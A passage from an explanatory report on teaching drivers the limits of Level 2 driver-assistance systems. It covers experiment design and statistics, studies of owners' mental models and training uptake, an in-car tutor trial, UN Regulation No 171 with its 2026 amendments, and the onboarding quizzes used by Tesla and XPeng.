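- Correct perfect scores. A hit rate of 100% gives an infinite *z*, so researchers often add half a hit to the count and one scene to the total. Twenty out of 20 then becomes 20.5 out of 21, with a *z* of 1.98.
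- Don't judge one driver by one test. With 20 scenes of each kind, a single driver could easily move from 0.84 to 1.56 by luck. The average over a whole group is far more reliable.

### How many drivers a test needs

The general course that Itoh tested appeared to cut the crash rate from 13% to 5% with one system and from 25% to 11% with another. Reductions this large would matter for road safety, so the number of drivers needed to confirm them is worth calculating.

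Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They also usually set a two-sided significance level of 5%, so that if the course did nothing, they would wrongly report a difference in either direction only one time in 20. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two crash rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of drivers in each group is approximately:

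*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 5% and 13%, the average is 9%. The numerator is (1.96 × 0.405 + 0.84 × 0.401)², or 1.28, and the denominator is 0.08², or 0.0064, which gives about 200 drivers per group. Rates of 11% and 25% give about 117 drivers per group.

Researchers in this field typically test 15 to 20 drivers per group. If the true crash rates were 5% with training and 13% without it, groups of 20 would be expected to have one crash among the trained drivers and two or three among the others. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would detect that difference only about 4% of the time. If the rates were 11% and 25%, it would detect the difference about 12% of the time. A designer therefore learns almost nothing about whether the course works from a small experiment that finds no significant effect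 on crashes.

A significant result from such a small experiment can also overstate the effect of training. If none of the 20 trained drivers crashed, at least five of the 20 untrained drivers would have to crash for the difference to be significant. The researchers would then report a fall of 25 percentage points or more, when the true fall was eight points. Groups of about 20 are large enough to detect only very large effects, such as a drop in the crash rate from 40% to 5%.

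Studies that measure takeover time need fewer participants than studies that count crashes, which partly explains why the measure is so popular. In the dense traffic condition of Körber's study, the takeover times of younger drivers without a secondary task had a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. With that much variation, a study needs about 22 drivers per group to detect a difference of one second and about 86 to detect a difference of half a second.

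Giving each driver several hazards also helps, but five hazards for one driver provide less information than one hazard each for five drivers, because someone who handles the first hazard badly is likely to handle the next one badly too. If the results for the same driver had a correlation of 0.2, five hazards would be worth about 2.8 independent ones, and 72 drivers per group could replace 200 who each face one hazard. However, only the first hazard can take a driver by surprise.

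### Common faults in the experiments

An owner may drive for months before the automation fails, but drivers in an experiment often meet a failure every few minutes. After the first one, they know what to expect. Soares and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that people take over faster if they have already done so in the same session. They also describe an experiment in which longer periods of automated driving led to slower reactions and sharper avoidance manoeuvres. A short test full of failures will therefore make almost any group of drivers look better prepared than they would be on a quiet motorway.

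Some drivers expect trouble before the first failure. Researchers in some of the 36 studies explained all of the system's limits beforehand, while others did not mention that the automation would fail. In nearly all the studies, drivers had a practice session, which usually included switching between automated and manual driving. If the practice includes takeovers, even the "untrained" group has had some training, and the course will look less useful than it is. Drivers may also take risks in a simulator that they would avoid on the road, because they know they can't get hurt, and this error does not necessarily cancel out the first.

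Groups being compared often train for different lengths of time. In Guangzhou, the drivers who practised takeovers trained for longer than those who only had lessons. A placebo course of the same length, like the one used in Massachusetts, would solve this. The Guangzhou experimenter also knew which group each driver was in, and an experimenter who knows this may judge ambiguous responses in the trained drivers' favour. Having one person teach and another run the test removes most of this risk, as long as the tester is not told who took which course.

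Another common fault is testing drivers on scenes copied from the lessons. A driver who learned about faded markings on a particular bend may remember the bend rather than understand the problem with the markings. The test can include a familiar scene, but it also needs a new example of the same limit and, ideally, a limit the course never mentioned. The researcher should report results for the three separately, since a driver who succeeds only on the familiar scene has learned very little that will be useful on the road.

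The choice of scene can affect the results more than the training does. *When Context Dominates* (2026) found that the type of hazard was the main influence on how people took over. Responses were longer and more variable with pedestrians than with crash scenes. The secondary task had little effect on driving, although it affected drivers' workload ratings and brain activity. If drivers met a pedestrian before the course and a crash scene after it, their control would probably look steadier even if they had learned nothing. Half the drivers should therefore get one set of scenes before the course and the other set after it, and the other half should get them in the opposite order.

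The test equipment can also affect the results. Soares and colleagues found faster takeovers and fewer crashes in experiments that used basic simulators and had no secondary task. A course tested on a laptop could therefore appear better than one tested in a full simulator, so each test needs its own comparison group.

Finally, most researchers test drivers on the day of the training, long before most owners would need it.

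### A review of 38 studies

These faults matter when reading the broadest recent review of the subject, *Mental models and driver takeover in automated vehicles*. In it, Nasser, Morrison and Wiggins (2025) analysed 38 peer-reviewed studies of how drivers' mental models relate to their performance when they take control, and grouped the findings under three themes: how well drivers understand the automation, how they direct their attention, and their attitudes towards the automation.

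They conclude that training and better car design both appear to improve drivers' mental models and performance. They see particular promise in designs that give the driver continuous, clear feedback about the system's state, and suggest that combining training with design could work best.

This conclusion is moderately good news for course designers, but they can't use it to estimate how many seconds a course would save or how many crashes it would prevent, because grouping findings by theme doesn't produce an average effect. "Performance" can also mean anything from a quicker glance to a safer manoeuvre. This kind of evidence can't support a claim much stronger than "appear to improve".

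Nasser trusts design more than training. He told Downes that it is "not realistic to expect a driver to undergo training" when buying a car with new features. His doubt is about whether buyers will take the training, and it doesn't mean that training fails when they do.

### A sound test, in order

The following plan is for testing a Level 2 course that aims to teach drivers to recognise silent failures. It avoids most of the faults above but would cost more than most of the published experiments.

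1. **Choose the main result before recruiting anyone.** It could be the share of drivers who take over before the first silent failure becomes dangerous. Write down the deadline, the definition of a takeover and the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of the course.
2. **Calculate the number of drivers.** If the budget covers only 20 per group, choose a measure for which 20 is enough, and don't make claims about crashes.
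3. **Assign drivers to groups at random.** One group takes the course and another has an equally long lesson on a different road safety topic. A third group could read the owner's manual, to show whether the course is better than what buyers already get.
4. **Measure what drivers can do beforehand, using video clips.** A full driving test at this stage would itself teach people to take over, as it seems to have done for Yao's untrained drivers. Use different clips after the course.
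5. **Teach the course, and record how long each driver spends on it.** The instructor should have no part in the later tests.
6. **Begin the driving test with a long, uneventful drive.** It should last at least half an hour and end with one silent failure. The tester should not know which group the driver is in, and should describe the study truthfully but broadly, as research on driving with automation. This first failure provides the main result.
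7. **Continue with a mixture of scenes.** Include equal numbers of normal and abnormal ones, in a different order for each driver, and calculate *d′* and *c*. Some of the abnormal scenes should show limits that the course didn't cover.
8. **Ask drivers to explain their decisions at the end.** Replay the scenes and ask what they noticed and why they acted. Asking during the drive would alert them to the next problem.
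9. **Test everyone again after a month or more, with new scenes.** Record how many people don't return, because those who do may be the keener ones.
10. **Include every driver in the results.** Give the counts for each group and scene, including needless takeovers and drivers who never responded.

A driving school can run a small experiment as part of its normal work. It could show each learner 20 abnormal and 20 normal clips before the course and a fresh set afterwards, swapping the two sets for every second learner. For a comparison group, it could randomly choose some learners to see both sets before the course. After a year, it would have results from far more people than most researchers do, but those results would show only whether learners recognise trouble on a screen when asked to look for it.

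## Getting drivers to take the training and keep what they learned

Training helps only the owners who take it. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2018 US survey of early adopters of driver assistance. The owner's manual was their most common source of information, but fewer than half had consulted it. Many had learned by trial and error or made no effort to learn, and only about one in ten had looked online.

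Dealers only partly fill the gap. In 2021 focus groups that Greatbatch and colleagues also cite, more than 75% of participants had received some instruction at a dealership, but fewer than 17% called it formal. Over half had used trial and error or the manual to learn their systems.

Trial and error works well for finding buttons but is much worse for learning what an automated car cannot handle. A driver may go months without encountering such a situation, and may make their first error at 120 km/h.

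### What six months of ownership teaches

*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) measured how much owners learn by themselves. It followed 37 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The owners took the same test six times in 24 weeks. The test had eight questions on what the system does and 15 on its limits.

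| Average | At the start | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Score on what the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Score on its limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence in their answers | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Only the rise in confidence was statistically significant. Even the small gain on limits may owe something to seeing the same questions six times.

Twelve of the 37 owners finished with fairly low scores, averaging 67%, and a confidence rating of 90%. Their confidence had risen by 18.5 points while their scores had fallen by 3.6. The fall may be chance, because the researchers grouped owners by their final results, which put anyone who did unusually badly on the last test in a weak group. The confidence is more worrying, because people who think they understand a system have no reason to look for a course.

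Carney and colleagues then compared the owners with two groups from an earlier study. After six months of use, the owners scored lower than drivers who had received a short but thorough introduction to cruise control, and higher than drivers with almost no training. This is the best evidence that brief formal instruction teaches drivers more than six months of use does. But the researchers had formed the high-scoring group by screening drivers as well as training them, so some of its advantage may have existed before the training.

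The advantage was also smaller during driving. In a simulator, 27 of the owners faced three situations that the cruise control did not respond to. The trained group reacted significantly sooner than the owners to a slow motorcycle, but not to a work zone or to a vehicle ahead that drifted towards the hard shoulder.

Drivers' understanding of a driver-assistance system seems to depend more on the situations they encounter than on how long they drive. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, drivers who experienced rare situations understood the system as well after one session as other drivers did after four. In an afternoon, a course can present rare situations that an owner would otherwise have to wait to encounter.

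### Which training drivers choose to use

Most researchers tell their participants to take the training. Greatbatch and colleagues, at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute and the AAA Foundation, wanted to know what training drivers would use if given the choice. They first invited specialists from fields including aviation safety and video game design to a workshop, which 14 experts attended. The experts discussed four ideas: a flip-book, a video on the parked car's screen, a demonstration by a person, and interactive lessons during the drive. They wanted training to be short, available more than once and, above all, not boring. They also suggested rewards such as insurance discounts, but the study did not test these.

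Thirty owners who regularly used Level 2 systems then took part in four focus groups. They liked the video and the interactive lessons, and thought the flip-book was useful as a quick reference. They did not want a demonstration from dealership staff. One participant expected to feel nervous, and others felt that buying the car had already taken long enough.

This is a problem for the dealer handover, which is otherwise a good time to practise with the controls. A dealer could offer the practice a week or two later, when the owner has real questions, but the experts doubted that many people would come back. The owners' preferences also call for some caution, because the owners had learned mainly by trial and error, and a few talked about their Level 2 car as if it could do more than it can.

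For the last stage, the researchers recruited 61 people with little or no experience of Level 2 and told them that the study was about an electric car. They covered the badges on the car, a Ford Mustang Mach-E, and gave its Level 2 system an invented name. Drivers were to use the system on a 107-mile round trip, mostly on a motorway. The researchers mentioned the training but did not ask anyone to take it.

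Every driver had a flip-book on the passenger seat. Thirty drivers could also watch a video while parked, and the other 31 could listen to six spoken messages of 15 to 60 seconds each. At six points on the route, a voice said that this might be a good time to learn about the system, and the driver pressed "yes" or "not now" on a screen.

| Training | Drivers who had access | Drivers who said they used it |
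|---|---|---|
| Spoken messages | 31 | 27 (87%) |
| Video in the parked car | 30 | 19 (63%) |
| Flip-book | 61 | 34 (56%) |

According to the car's records, 25 of the 31 drivers (81%) played at least five of the six messages, and 23 played all six. Sixteen played all six in a row when first invited. Drivers evidently didn't mind three minutes of teaching once it had started. They seemed attentive on 40 of the 54 occasions when they played messages, and inattentive throughout on 13.

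The difference between messages and video in the table may be due to how drivers were invited to use them. A voice invited drivers to hear the messages, while only a notice on the screen invited them to watch the video. Counting the flip-book as well, 29 of 31 drivers in one group and 25 of 30 in the other used some form of training, which is not a significant difference. All these figures are probably higher than a carmaker would see, because the drivers had volunteered for a study and had just heard that the training was available.

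The study measured whether people used the training and did not test what they learned. Drivers given the messages kept the Level 2 system on for 74% of the outward journey, compared with 55% for those given the video, but that doesn't show they used the system more wisely.

The messages also came too late for 18 of the 31 drivers, who already had the system on when they reached the first invitation. The researchers placed the invitations on straight stretches with no merging traffic, which a carmaker could not guarantee on every road. A sensible compromise would be for the car to speak its invitation while parked. Nobody has tried this, but it would keep the voice, which may be what worked, and avoid distracting people while they drive.

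### Hi-Drive's public courses

European motoring clubs have tried a more traditional approach. Beckmann, Fesalbon and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes of the educational campaign and driver training*, describe courses that the EU-funded Hi-Drive project ran between September 2024 and March 2025. The courses reached 172 people: 53 in Slovenia, 53 in Belgium, 45 in Spain and 21 in Germany, seven of whom trained in a simulator.

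The courses outside the simulator combined classroom theory, exercises on a track and a drive on public roads. In Belgium, participants reversed towards a foam obstacle until the emergency brake stopped the car. They watched a car park itself, then used adaptive cruise control to follow another vehicle round the track as it slowed, stopped and pulled away. Afterwards they took turns driving three cars on the E19 motorway, where they tried lane centring and blind spot monitoring.

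These exercises mostly showed the systems working as intended. The simulator course in Germany showed more of their limits. It took about 90 minutes and alternated videos with drives. In the last drive, the cruise control failed to react to stationary vehicles, lost track of the vehicle it was following, and accelerated in bends and before junctions. It would be unsafe to stage most of these failures on a track with members of the public.

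Participants answered true-or-false questions about four driver assistance systems before and after the course, and rated their attitudes from 1 to 5. Their knowledge improved significantly, as did their willingness to use the systems (4.13 to 4.26) and their ratings of how easy to use (3.65 to 4.03) and how useful (3.82 to 3.98) the systems were. Average trust stayed almost the same, at 3.63 before and 3.60 after.

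Questionnaires like these can show that people enjoyed the day and remembered what the instructor had said a few hours earlier, but not whether they would notice a problem on the road or take over in time. The first questionnaire may also have prompted some people to listen for the answers, and there was no comparison group to check this against. Average trust did not change, but trust could still have become better calibrated if overly trusting people came to trust the car less and overly wary people came to trust it more.

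The participants were not typical drivers either. Of the 172, 135 were men, and 57% already used driver assistance every day. People who give up a day for a course on driver assistance are presumably interested in the subject, and the drivers who most need the training may be the least likely to apply.

All 14 instructors the project interviewed thought the training had improved drivers' understanding and confidence, but they were judging their own work, and their practical advice is more useful. They preferred teaching two or three people per car, but favoured one-to-one teaching for older drivers, who found it hard to apply to their own car what they had learned in an unfamiliar one. Whenever possible, a club should let people train in their own cars.

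### Drivers who miss the lesson

A course at the point of sale reaches only the first buyer. Someone who later buys the car privately never meets a dealer, and a survey cited by Greatbatch and colleagues found that used-car owners were less able than new-car owners to explain features such as adaptive cruise control. More people will buy cars with automation second-hand in the coming years. In 2023, only about 5% of registered vehicles in the United States had Level 2 automation, but more than half of that year's new models offered it, and most of those cars will eventually be resold.

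Borrowers and renters may not know that the car has such a system. In about two in five vehicles involved in fatal crashes, according to research in the same review, the driver was not the registered owner. A course for registered owners would miss these drivers. However, they include husbands and wives who drive the car daily, so the figure doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the crashes.

A lesson stored in the car reaches all of these people, even when the flip-book has gone missing. But the car has to recognise when a driver is new. The Virginia Tech workshop suggested using the driver's key or phone for this, which would also let the car skip lessons the driver has already completed. The car would mistake someone with a borrowed key for the key's owner, so it should also ask whether the driver is new.

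### Why good knowledge goes out of date

Drivers forget limits they don't encounter, as Beggiato's drivers did on their single test route. The problem is worst for rare failures, which are the ones a course is meant to teach. The Tsukuba drivers kept learning from repeated takeovers, but an owner whose car works perfectly for a year gets no such practice and sees every day that nothing goes wrong.

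Drivers who remember their training perfectly may still be wrong after a software update, even one that improves the system. Suppose a car steers only on motorways, and an update lets it steer on country roads too. Its owner has learned about worn markings and road works, but not about cyclists, junctions or tractors, because the car never used to steer where they were common. An update that removes an ability the driver has come to rely on is even more dangerous.

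Owners in the Virginia Tech focus groups often did not know when their cars had received an update. They wanted to hear what had changed, and said they would be more willing to take training if carmakers explained updates better.

### A tutor in the car

*Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a digital tutor that teaches drivers gradually during ordinary journeys. The tutor introduces one function on an empty, straight road, lets the driver try it, and gives feedback afterwards. When the car approaches a situation where one of its limits applies, the tutor reminds the driver of that limit. It never says whether to take over, because a car that could judge that reliably would have little need for the driver.

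A simulator study at the University of Twente tested a prototype tutor with 38 students and staff. The Level 2 car had five functions, including cruise control, lane keeping and obstacle detection. Half the drivers had the tutor, which spoke and projected pictures onto the windscreen. The other half spent ten minutes before driving reading a brochure with the same facts. All the drivers had to switch the system off in situations it could not handle and could leave it on otherwise.

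The tutor was active only in the first session, which had ten scenes. The second session came after a ten-minute break and the third after two weeks, each with eight scenes. Half the scenes in every session required a takeover. Only 22 drivers, 11 from each group, came back for the third session.

| Session | Left on when unsafe: brochure | Left on when unsafe: tutor | Needless takeovers: brochure | Needless takeovers: tutor |
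|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with the tutor active | 27 | 13 | 38 | 33 |
| Second, same day | 16 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| Third, two weeks later | 6 | 2 | 7 | 15 |

With the tutor active, drivers made half as many dangerous mistakes. They also took over earlier in three of the five scenes that required it. In the fog scene, for example, they took over 11.3 seconds before a possible collision, compared with 3.5 seconds for the brochure group. The reminders must explain some of this, because a voice that mentions fog as it appears works rather like a warning, even if its designers did not intend one.

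The third session is the better test of what drivers had kept. The tutor group still made fewer dangerous mistakes, but took over needlessly about twice as often. Each group faced 44 scenes that required a takeover and 44 that did not. The tutor group had 42 hits and 15 false alarms, while the brochure group had 38 hits and 7 false alarms. Sensitivity (*d′*), which measures how well drivers told the two kinds of scene apart, comes to about 2.1 for both groups. Bias (*c*) is −0.64 for the tutor group and −0.05 for the brochure group, which means the tutor group was more inclined to take over in either kind of scene.

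After two weeks, drivers who had used the tutor were no better at telling safe scenes from unsafe ones, although with only 11 drivers in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a real difference. They had become more cautious, perhaps because the tutor kept mentioning limits, as Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest. Caution is useful at Level 2, but a much simpler lesson could produce it.

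The idea may suit refresher teaching better than first lessons, though the experiment did not test it that way. The tutor could bring up a rare situation during a common one that resembles it, for instance by mentioning a broken-down car as the driver approaches slow traffic. The carmaker could change the lessons with each software update. However, the researchers did not measure how much the voice and pictures distracted drivers. A person also had to trigger the feedback by hand, so a production car would need to assess the driver's decisions automatically.

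### A schedule for the first year

The table shows what a carmaker or driving school could offer a Level 2 owner. Researchers have tested some parts much better than others.

| When | What the driver gets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first use | An interactive tutorial with clips of roads, then practice with the controls | Tested. It improves knowledge, but its effect on driving varies |
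| First five drives | One short lesson before each drive, about a rare situation | Partly tested. Many drivers will play short messages, and meeting rare situations speeds up learning. Nobody has tested these lessons together |
| After a month, then every six months | Ten new clips, with teaching only on the mistakes | Untested. Unused knowledge fades, but no experiment shows how often to refresh it |
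| After an update that moves a limit | A notice in the parked car, with one new scene | Untested. Owners say they want to know |
| When someone new drives | A two-minute version of the first lesson | Untested. Many drivers are not the owner |

Five drives is a reasonable length for the early lessons because trust levelled off at about that point in Beggiato's study. The refresher should start with the clips, so someone who still knows the limits can finish in a few minutes. Half the clips should show roads the car can handle, or the refresher may only make people warier, as the tutor seems to have done. Where possible, drivers should see the failure before they get the explanation, an order that seemed to help in the Nara experiment.

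Some carmakers may prefer to make the first lesson compulsory, which would solve the problem of uptake but not of forgetting. An update notice can be very short as long as it tells the driver what to do. For the car that has just learned to steer on country roads, "Lane centring is now available on more roads" would be accurate and nearly useless. A better notice would be:

"Your car can now steer on country roads. It may not react to cyclists or to traffic at junctions. Watch for both, and brake yourself."

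## What carmakers and regulators require before the system can be switched on

A carmaker can ensure that every new user gets a lesson by locking the system until they take it. Tesla does this in the Netherlands and XPeng in China. The main international regulation for Level 2 cars doesn't require such a lock, and the lock guarantees only that the driver has reached the end of the lesson.

### Information, a tutorial or a pass

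Providing information means making a manual, website or video available to the owner. The system switches on even if nobody has looked at the material.

A compulsory tutorial keeps the system locked until the lesson has played to the end, but the driver may not have watched it. A compulsory pass also requires the driver to answer questions correctly.

How well a pass demonstrates a driver's understanding depends on the questions and on what happens after a wrong answer. With a single yes-or-no question and unlimited attempts, everyone passes by the second try. Suppose a driver sees ten stretches of road, has to say whether the car can handle each one, and needs eight correct answers to pass. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing on one attempt and about a 16% chance over three attempts with new scenes each time. If a retake repeats the same ten scenes after the driver has seen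 the answers, the test does little more than teach those answers.

### What UN Regulation No 171 requires

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets the rules for many Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems", in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation came into force on 22 September 2024. A national authority checks each type of vehicle against it before approving the vehicle. Some simpler steering systems are approved under an older regulation instead.

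Paragraph 5.6 covers information for drivers. In addition to the user manual, the manufacturer must provide clear and easily accessible information about the system in that type of vehicle, free of charge. It can be a document, a video or a website, and people without technical knowledge must be able to understand it. It has to cover at least:

- the driver's responsibilities and the appropriate use of the system
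- what the system does and how far it helps
- its capabilities, its limitations and its "system boundaries", which are roughly its operating conditions
- its modes, and how the car changes from one to another
- how the car detects that the driver has stopped paying attention
- privacy
- how to switch the system on and off and how to override it
- what its displays, messages and signals mean
- what the car does when it reaches a boundary, goes beyond one or has a fault

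The manufacturer must not describe the system in a way that would mislead customers about its capabilities, its limits or its level of automation.

That is a good list of what must be provided, but no driver has to read any of it. Paragraph 15 of the regulation's introduction states that the regulation sets no requirements for drivers, and that neither it nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand the material. Paragraph 14 notes that drivers need enough knowledge to use these systems safely. It suggests improving the education and reassessment of drivers, and standardising displays and controls so that people can move between makes, but the regulation itself does neither.

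Paragraph 5.3.5.4 requires the manufacturer to document every declared boundary that the car cannot detect, and to convince the authority that this inability does not make the system unsafe. It is one of the most useful paragraphs for a course designer, because the manufacturer's documentation already contains much of the material for a lesson on failures that the car gives no warning of.

Paragraph 5.6 entitles drivers to information about the system's limits, but doesn't require the manufacturer to say which ones the car can't detect. Someone who reads that a system is not designed for heavy rain could reasonably assume that it will switch itself off when the rain gets heavy. A tutorial could correct this by adding a sentence to each limit saying whether the car can detect it.

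The regulation relies much more on the car monitoring the driver. Above 10 km/h, the car must issue a warning once the driver has looked away for five seconds, and must strengthen it within another three seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a safe stop within ten more seconds. These limits add up to 18 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 600 metres, though manufacturers can make the car act sooner. UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but not paying attention.

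### The 2026 amendments

In June 2026, the UN committee that votes on these regulations adopted a second series of amendments to Regulation No 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, had described the changes in January in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The amendments let a Level 2 car start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere, including in towns.

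The 2026 changes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include stricter monitoring of the driver's attention, new tests and the reporting of serious crashes. The summaries list no change to paragraph 5.6, so the duty to inform drivers seems to have stayed the same while the cars gained new abilities. A carmaker should check this against the adopted text. The information still has to change, because it must describe what each new system can and can't do.

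GRVA, a UN working party on automated vehicles, sent a further supplement for a vote in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The supplement would extend hands-free driving to "highway-like" roads, which have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier or gap between opposing traffic, and no junctions or pedestrian crossings at road level.

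Unlike a motorway, such a road can be open to cyclists and pedestrians. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the manufacturer would have to show that the car copes safely with cyclists, and at least seven seconds before the road ends, the car would have to tell the driver to hold the wheel. At the permitted 130 km/h, that is about 250 metres. A driver who had learned to use the system on motorways might not expect a cyclist on such a familiar kind of road, so a carmaker that adds this ability should include the situation in its tutorial.

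Some governments have doubts about the pace of change. In January, China's representative at GRVA asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each series adds new uses rather than correcting safety problems in the previous one. Norway also worried that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring Level 2 too close to full automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

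### Tesla's two questions

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after more than a year and a half of tests. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, and they remain responsible throughout, according to RDW's *explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*.

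The system reached existing cars as a software update. One owner received it almost as soon as RDW approved it, according to Tesla North's *First Tesla FSD Rollout in Netherlands Requires Mandatory Safety Quiz* (2026). A software update involves no dealer handover, so the lesson on the car's screen may be the only one an owner gets.

That lesson is compulsory. Drivers have to complete a tutorial and a quiz before they first activate the system, The Next Web (2026) reported. Tesla North describes a long educational video followed by a short quiz. The tutorial mainly explains what the buttons do and how to tell when the system is active, according to Stumpf, in *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe*. The quiz then has two questions:

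- "Select the image where FSD (Supervised) is active."
- "Are you responsible for safe vehicle operation while FSD (Supervised) is active?"

The question that asks drivers to recognise the right picture of the display is more useful than it seems, because a driver who believes the car is steering when it isn't will do nothing as it leaves the lane. Studies of Level 2 cars have found that drivers lose track of what is switched on. But recognising the right picture in a parked car is much easier than noticing a small change on the display at 100 km/h.

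The question about responsibility addresses a real misunderstanding, which the name "Full Self-Driving" encourages. But it is almost useless as a test, because it includes the word "Supervised" and anyone who wants to use the system can see which answer will unlock it. Most of the drivers who hit the inflatable car in Victor's experiment would presumably have answered "yes".

A driver could answer both questions correctly without being able to name one situation the system can't handle. Neither question tests whether the driver can recognise such a situation, which is the driver's main task when the car gives no warning.

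A third question could begin to test this. The screen might show ten seconds of road works in which the old lane markings run beside the new ones and the display looks normal, then ask, "Would you take over here?" A similar clip with clear markings would catch drivers who answer "yes" to everything. (The example is invented, and Tesla would have to use the limits of its European software. RDW warns that the American version is not comparable.)

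Both Stumpf and Jalopnik's *European Tesla Owners Now Have Full Self-Driving* link the quiz to Regulation No 171, which they describe as requiring drivers to be educated. The words they quote come from paragraph 14 of the regulation's introduction, which is about giving drivers appropriate information. The regulation's section on driver information doesn't require a quiz, so Tesla appears to have gone further than that section does. Another country applying the same text therefore couldn't use it to require a better quiz, or any quiz.

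The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands. To extend it to the rest of the European Union, RDW has to apply to the European Commission and win a majority of the member states' votes in the responsible committee. After a parliamentary debate on 16 June, RDW again described the approval as valid for use in the Netherlands. The two quiz questions are the ones reporters saw in April. Tesla can change them with any software update, so anyone judging the quiz should look at the version now in the car.

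RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* also gave early results in June: nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents. This is good news but weak evidence that the quiz works, because the average was only about 600 km per car and there was no comparison group of drivers who had skipped the lesson. Even if "relevant incidents" includes every serious crash, none in 24 million kilometres is compatible with a true rate of one per 8 million kilometres, which is much higher than the rate of fatal crashes in ordinary driving.

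RDW doesn't credit the quiz with making the system safe either. In April, it said strict monitoring of the driver made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In June, it gave the same reason but called the system "at least as safe". Neither explanation mentions the tutorial. RDW has also told Tesla to report every month instead of every year, which should reveal problems sooner.

### XPeng's ten-minute test

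XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, makes customers complete a tutorial and pass a test in the car before they can unlock its automated functions. Brian Gu, its co-president, said the company pioneered the requirement when it launched the technology in China, according to Auto Express' *China's XPeng enforces special driving test for users of autonomous cars*, which calls him the CEO. Gu called the requirement "necessary" for European customers too, and said the whole routine was "a 10-minute process".

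Gu did not describe the questions or the pass mark, so the test could be much better than Tesla's or no better. Ten minutes is enough for some useful practice, such as eight 30-second clips, each followed by 45 seconds for an answer and an explanation. It isn't enough to cover every limit of a system that works in cities as well as on motorways. The Southampton package was much longer, and it was not clearly better than a manual.

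The purpose of the test matters as much as its length. Gu complained that consumers don't know how to use these functions or "how simple it is", and XPeng's own figure is that only 13% of Europeans would get into a self-driving car. A company with those concerns has a reason to make its tutorial reassuring. Gu also expects carmakers to take customers on special test-drive routes to see the technology work in fairly controlled conditions. A route that showed only successes would have the same fault as the Pennsylvania simulator, so the route should include at least one place where the salesperson switches the system off and explains why.

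### China, Britain and the United States

XPeng's requirement seems to have begun as company policy, since Gu presents it as XPeng's own idea. China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the country was following the UN regulation closely while developing its own corresponding national standard.

Britain is still gathering evidence on the newer Level 2 systems. In 2024, the Department for Transport commissioned a research review from the National Centre for Social Research, and published it as *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). The reviewers analysed 59 academic studies published since 2017 and found that drivers had a limited understanding of their own responsibilities and of what the cars could do. Drivers also often overestimated how well the systems coped with bad conditions and complex traffic.

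The review suggests that policymakers explore how best to teach drivers, through driving schools, online courses and tutorials in the car. It doesn't recommend a compulsory test. It lists seven papers that recommended driver education and 16 that recommended changes to the car, such as clearer displays and better monitoring of the driver. Several recommended both.

The advice on what to teach isn't entirely consistent. One of the review's key findings is that training should be detailed, but it cites DeGuzman and Donmez's argument that nobody can remember every limit while driving. Another suggestion is to make drivers aware of the gaps in their knowledge, which would suit the confident owners who scored low in Carney's study. A test that drivers fail at first may reveal those gaps to them better than any explanation.

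The Department for Transport also warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on these studies for the newest systems, which can start manoeuvres themselves. Many of the studies were small, few were British, and a driver who only supervises may behave differently from one who has to confirm each lane change.

British law has separate rules for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat would not be liable for how such a car drives, but the relevant provisions had not taken effect when the review appeared in March 2026. The Highway Code already tells users of a self-driving car, which could include one with an automated lane keeping system (ALKS), to stay able to take control when the car prompts them, but it doesn't require them to take a course first.

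In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the authorities check them afterwards, as RDW explains. No official therefore examines a tutorial before customers use it. Carmakers must report crashes involving these systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, so a bad tutorial might be discovered only after people have crashed.

NHTSA's voluntary 2017 guidance encourages companies to educate consumers about automated driving, but it covers only Level 3 and above. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run the licensing offices, also publishes guidelines on automated vehicles. It can recommend that states change how they teach and test drivers, but can't require it.

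| Rule or practice | What a driver must do before first use | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No 171 | Nothing | Yes, on carmakers seeking approval under it, but not on drivers |
| Tesla's tutorial in the Netherlands | Complete the tutorial and quiz | In effect, because the system stays locked |
| XPeng's tutorial | Complete the tutorial and pass a test | In effect, because the functions stay locked |
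| Chinese national standard | Still in development in January 2026 | Not at that date |
| Department for Transport review | Nothing | No, it is evidence for policymakers |
| NHTSA's 2017 guidance | Nothing | No, it is voluntary |
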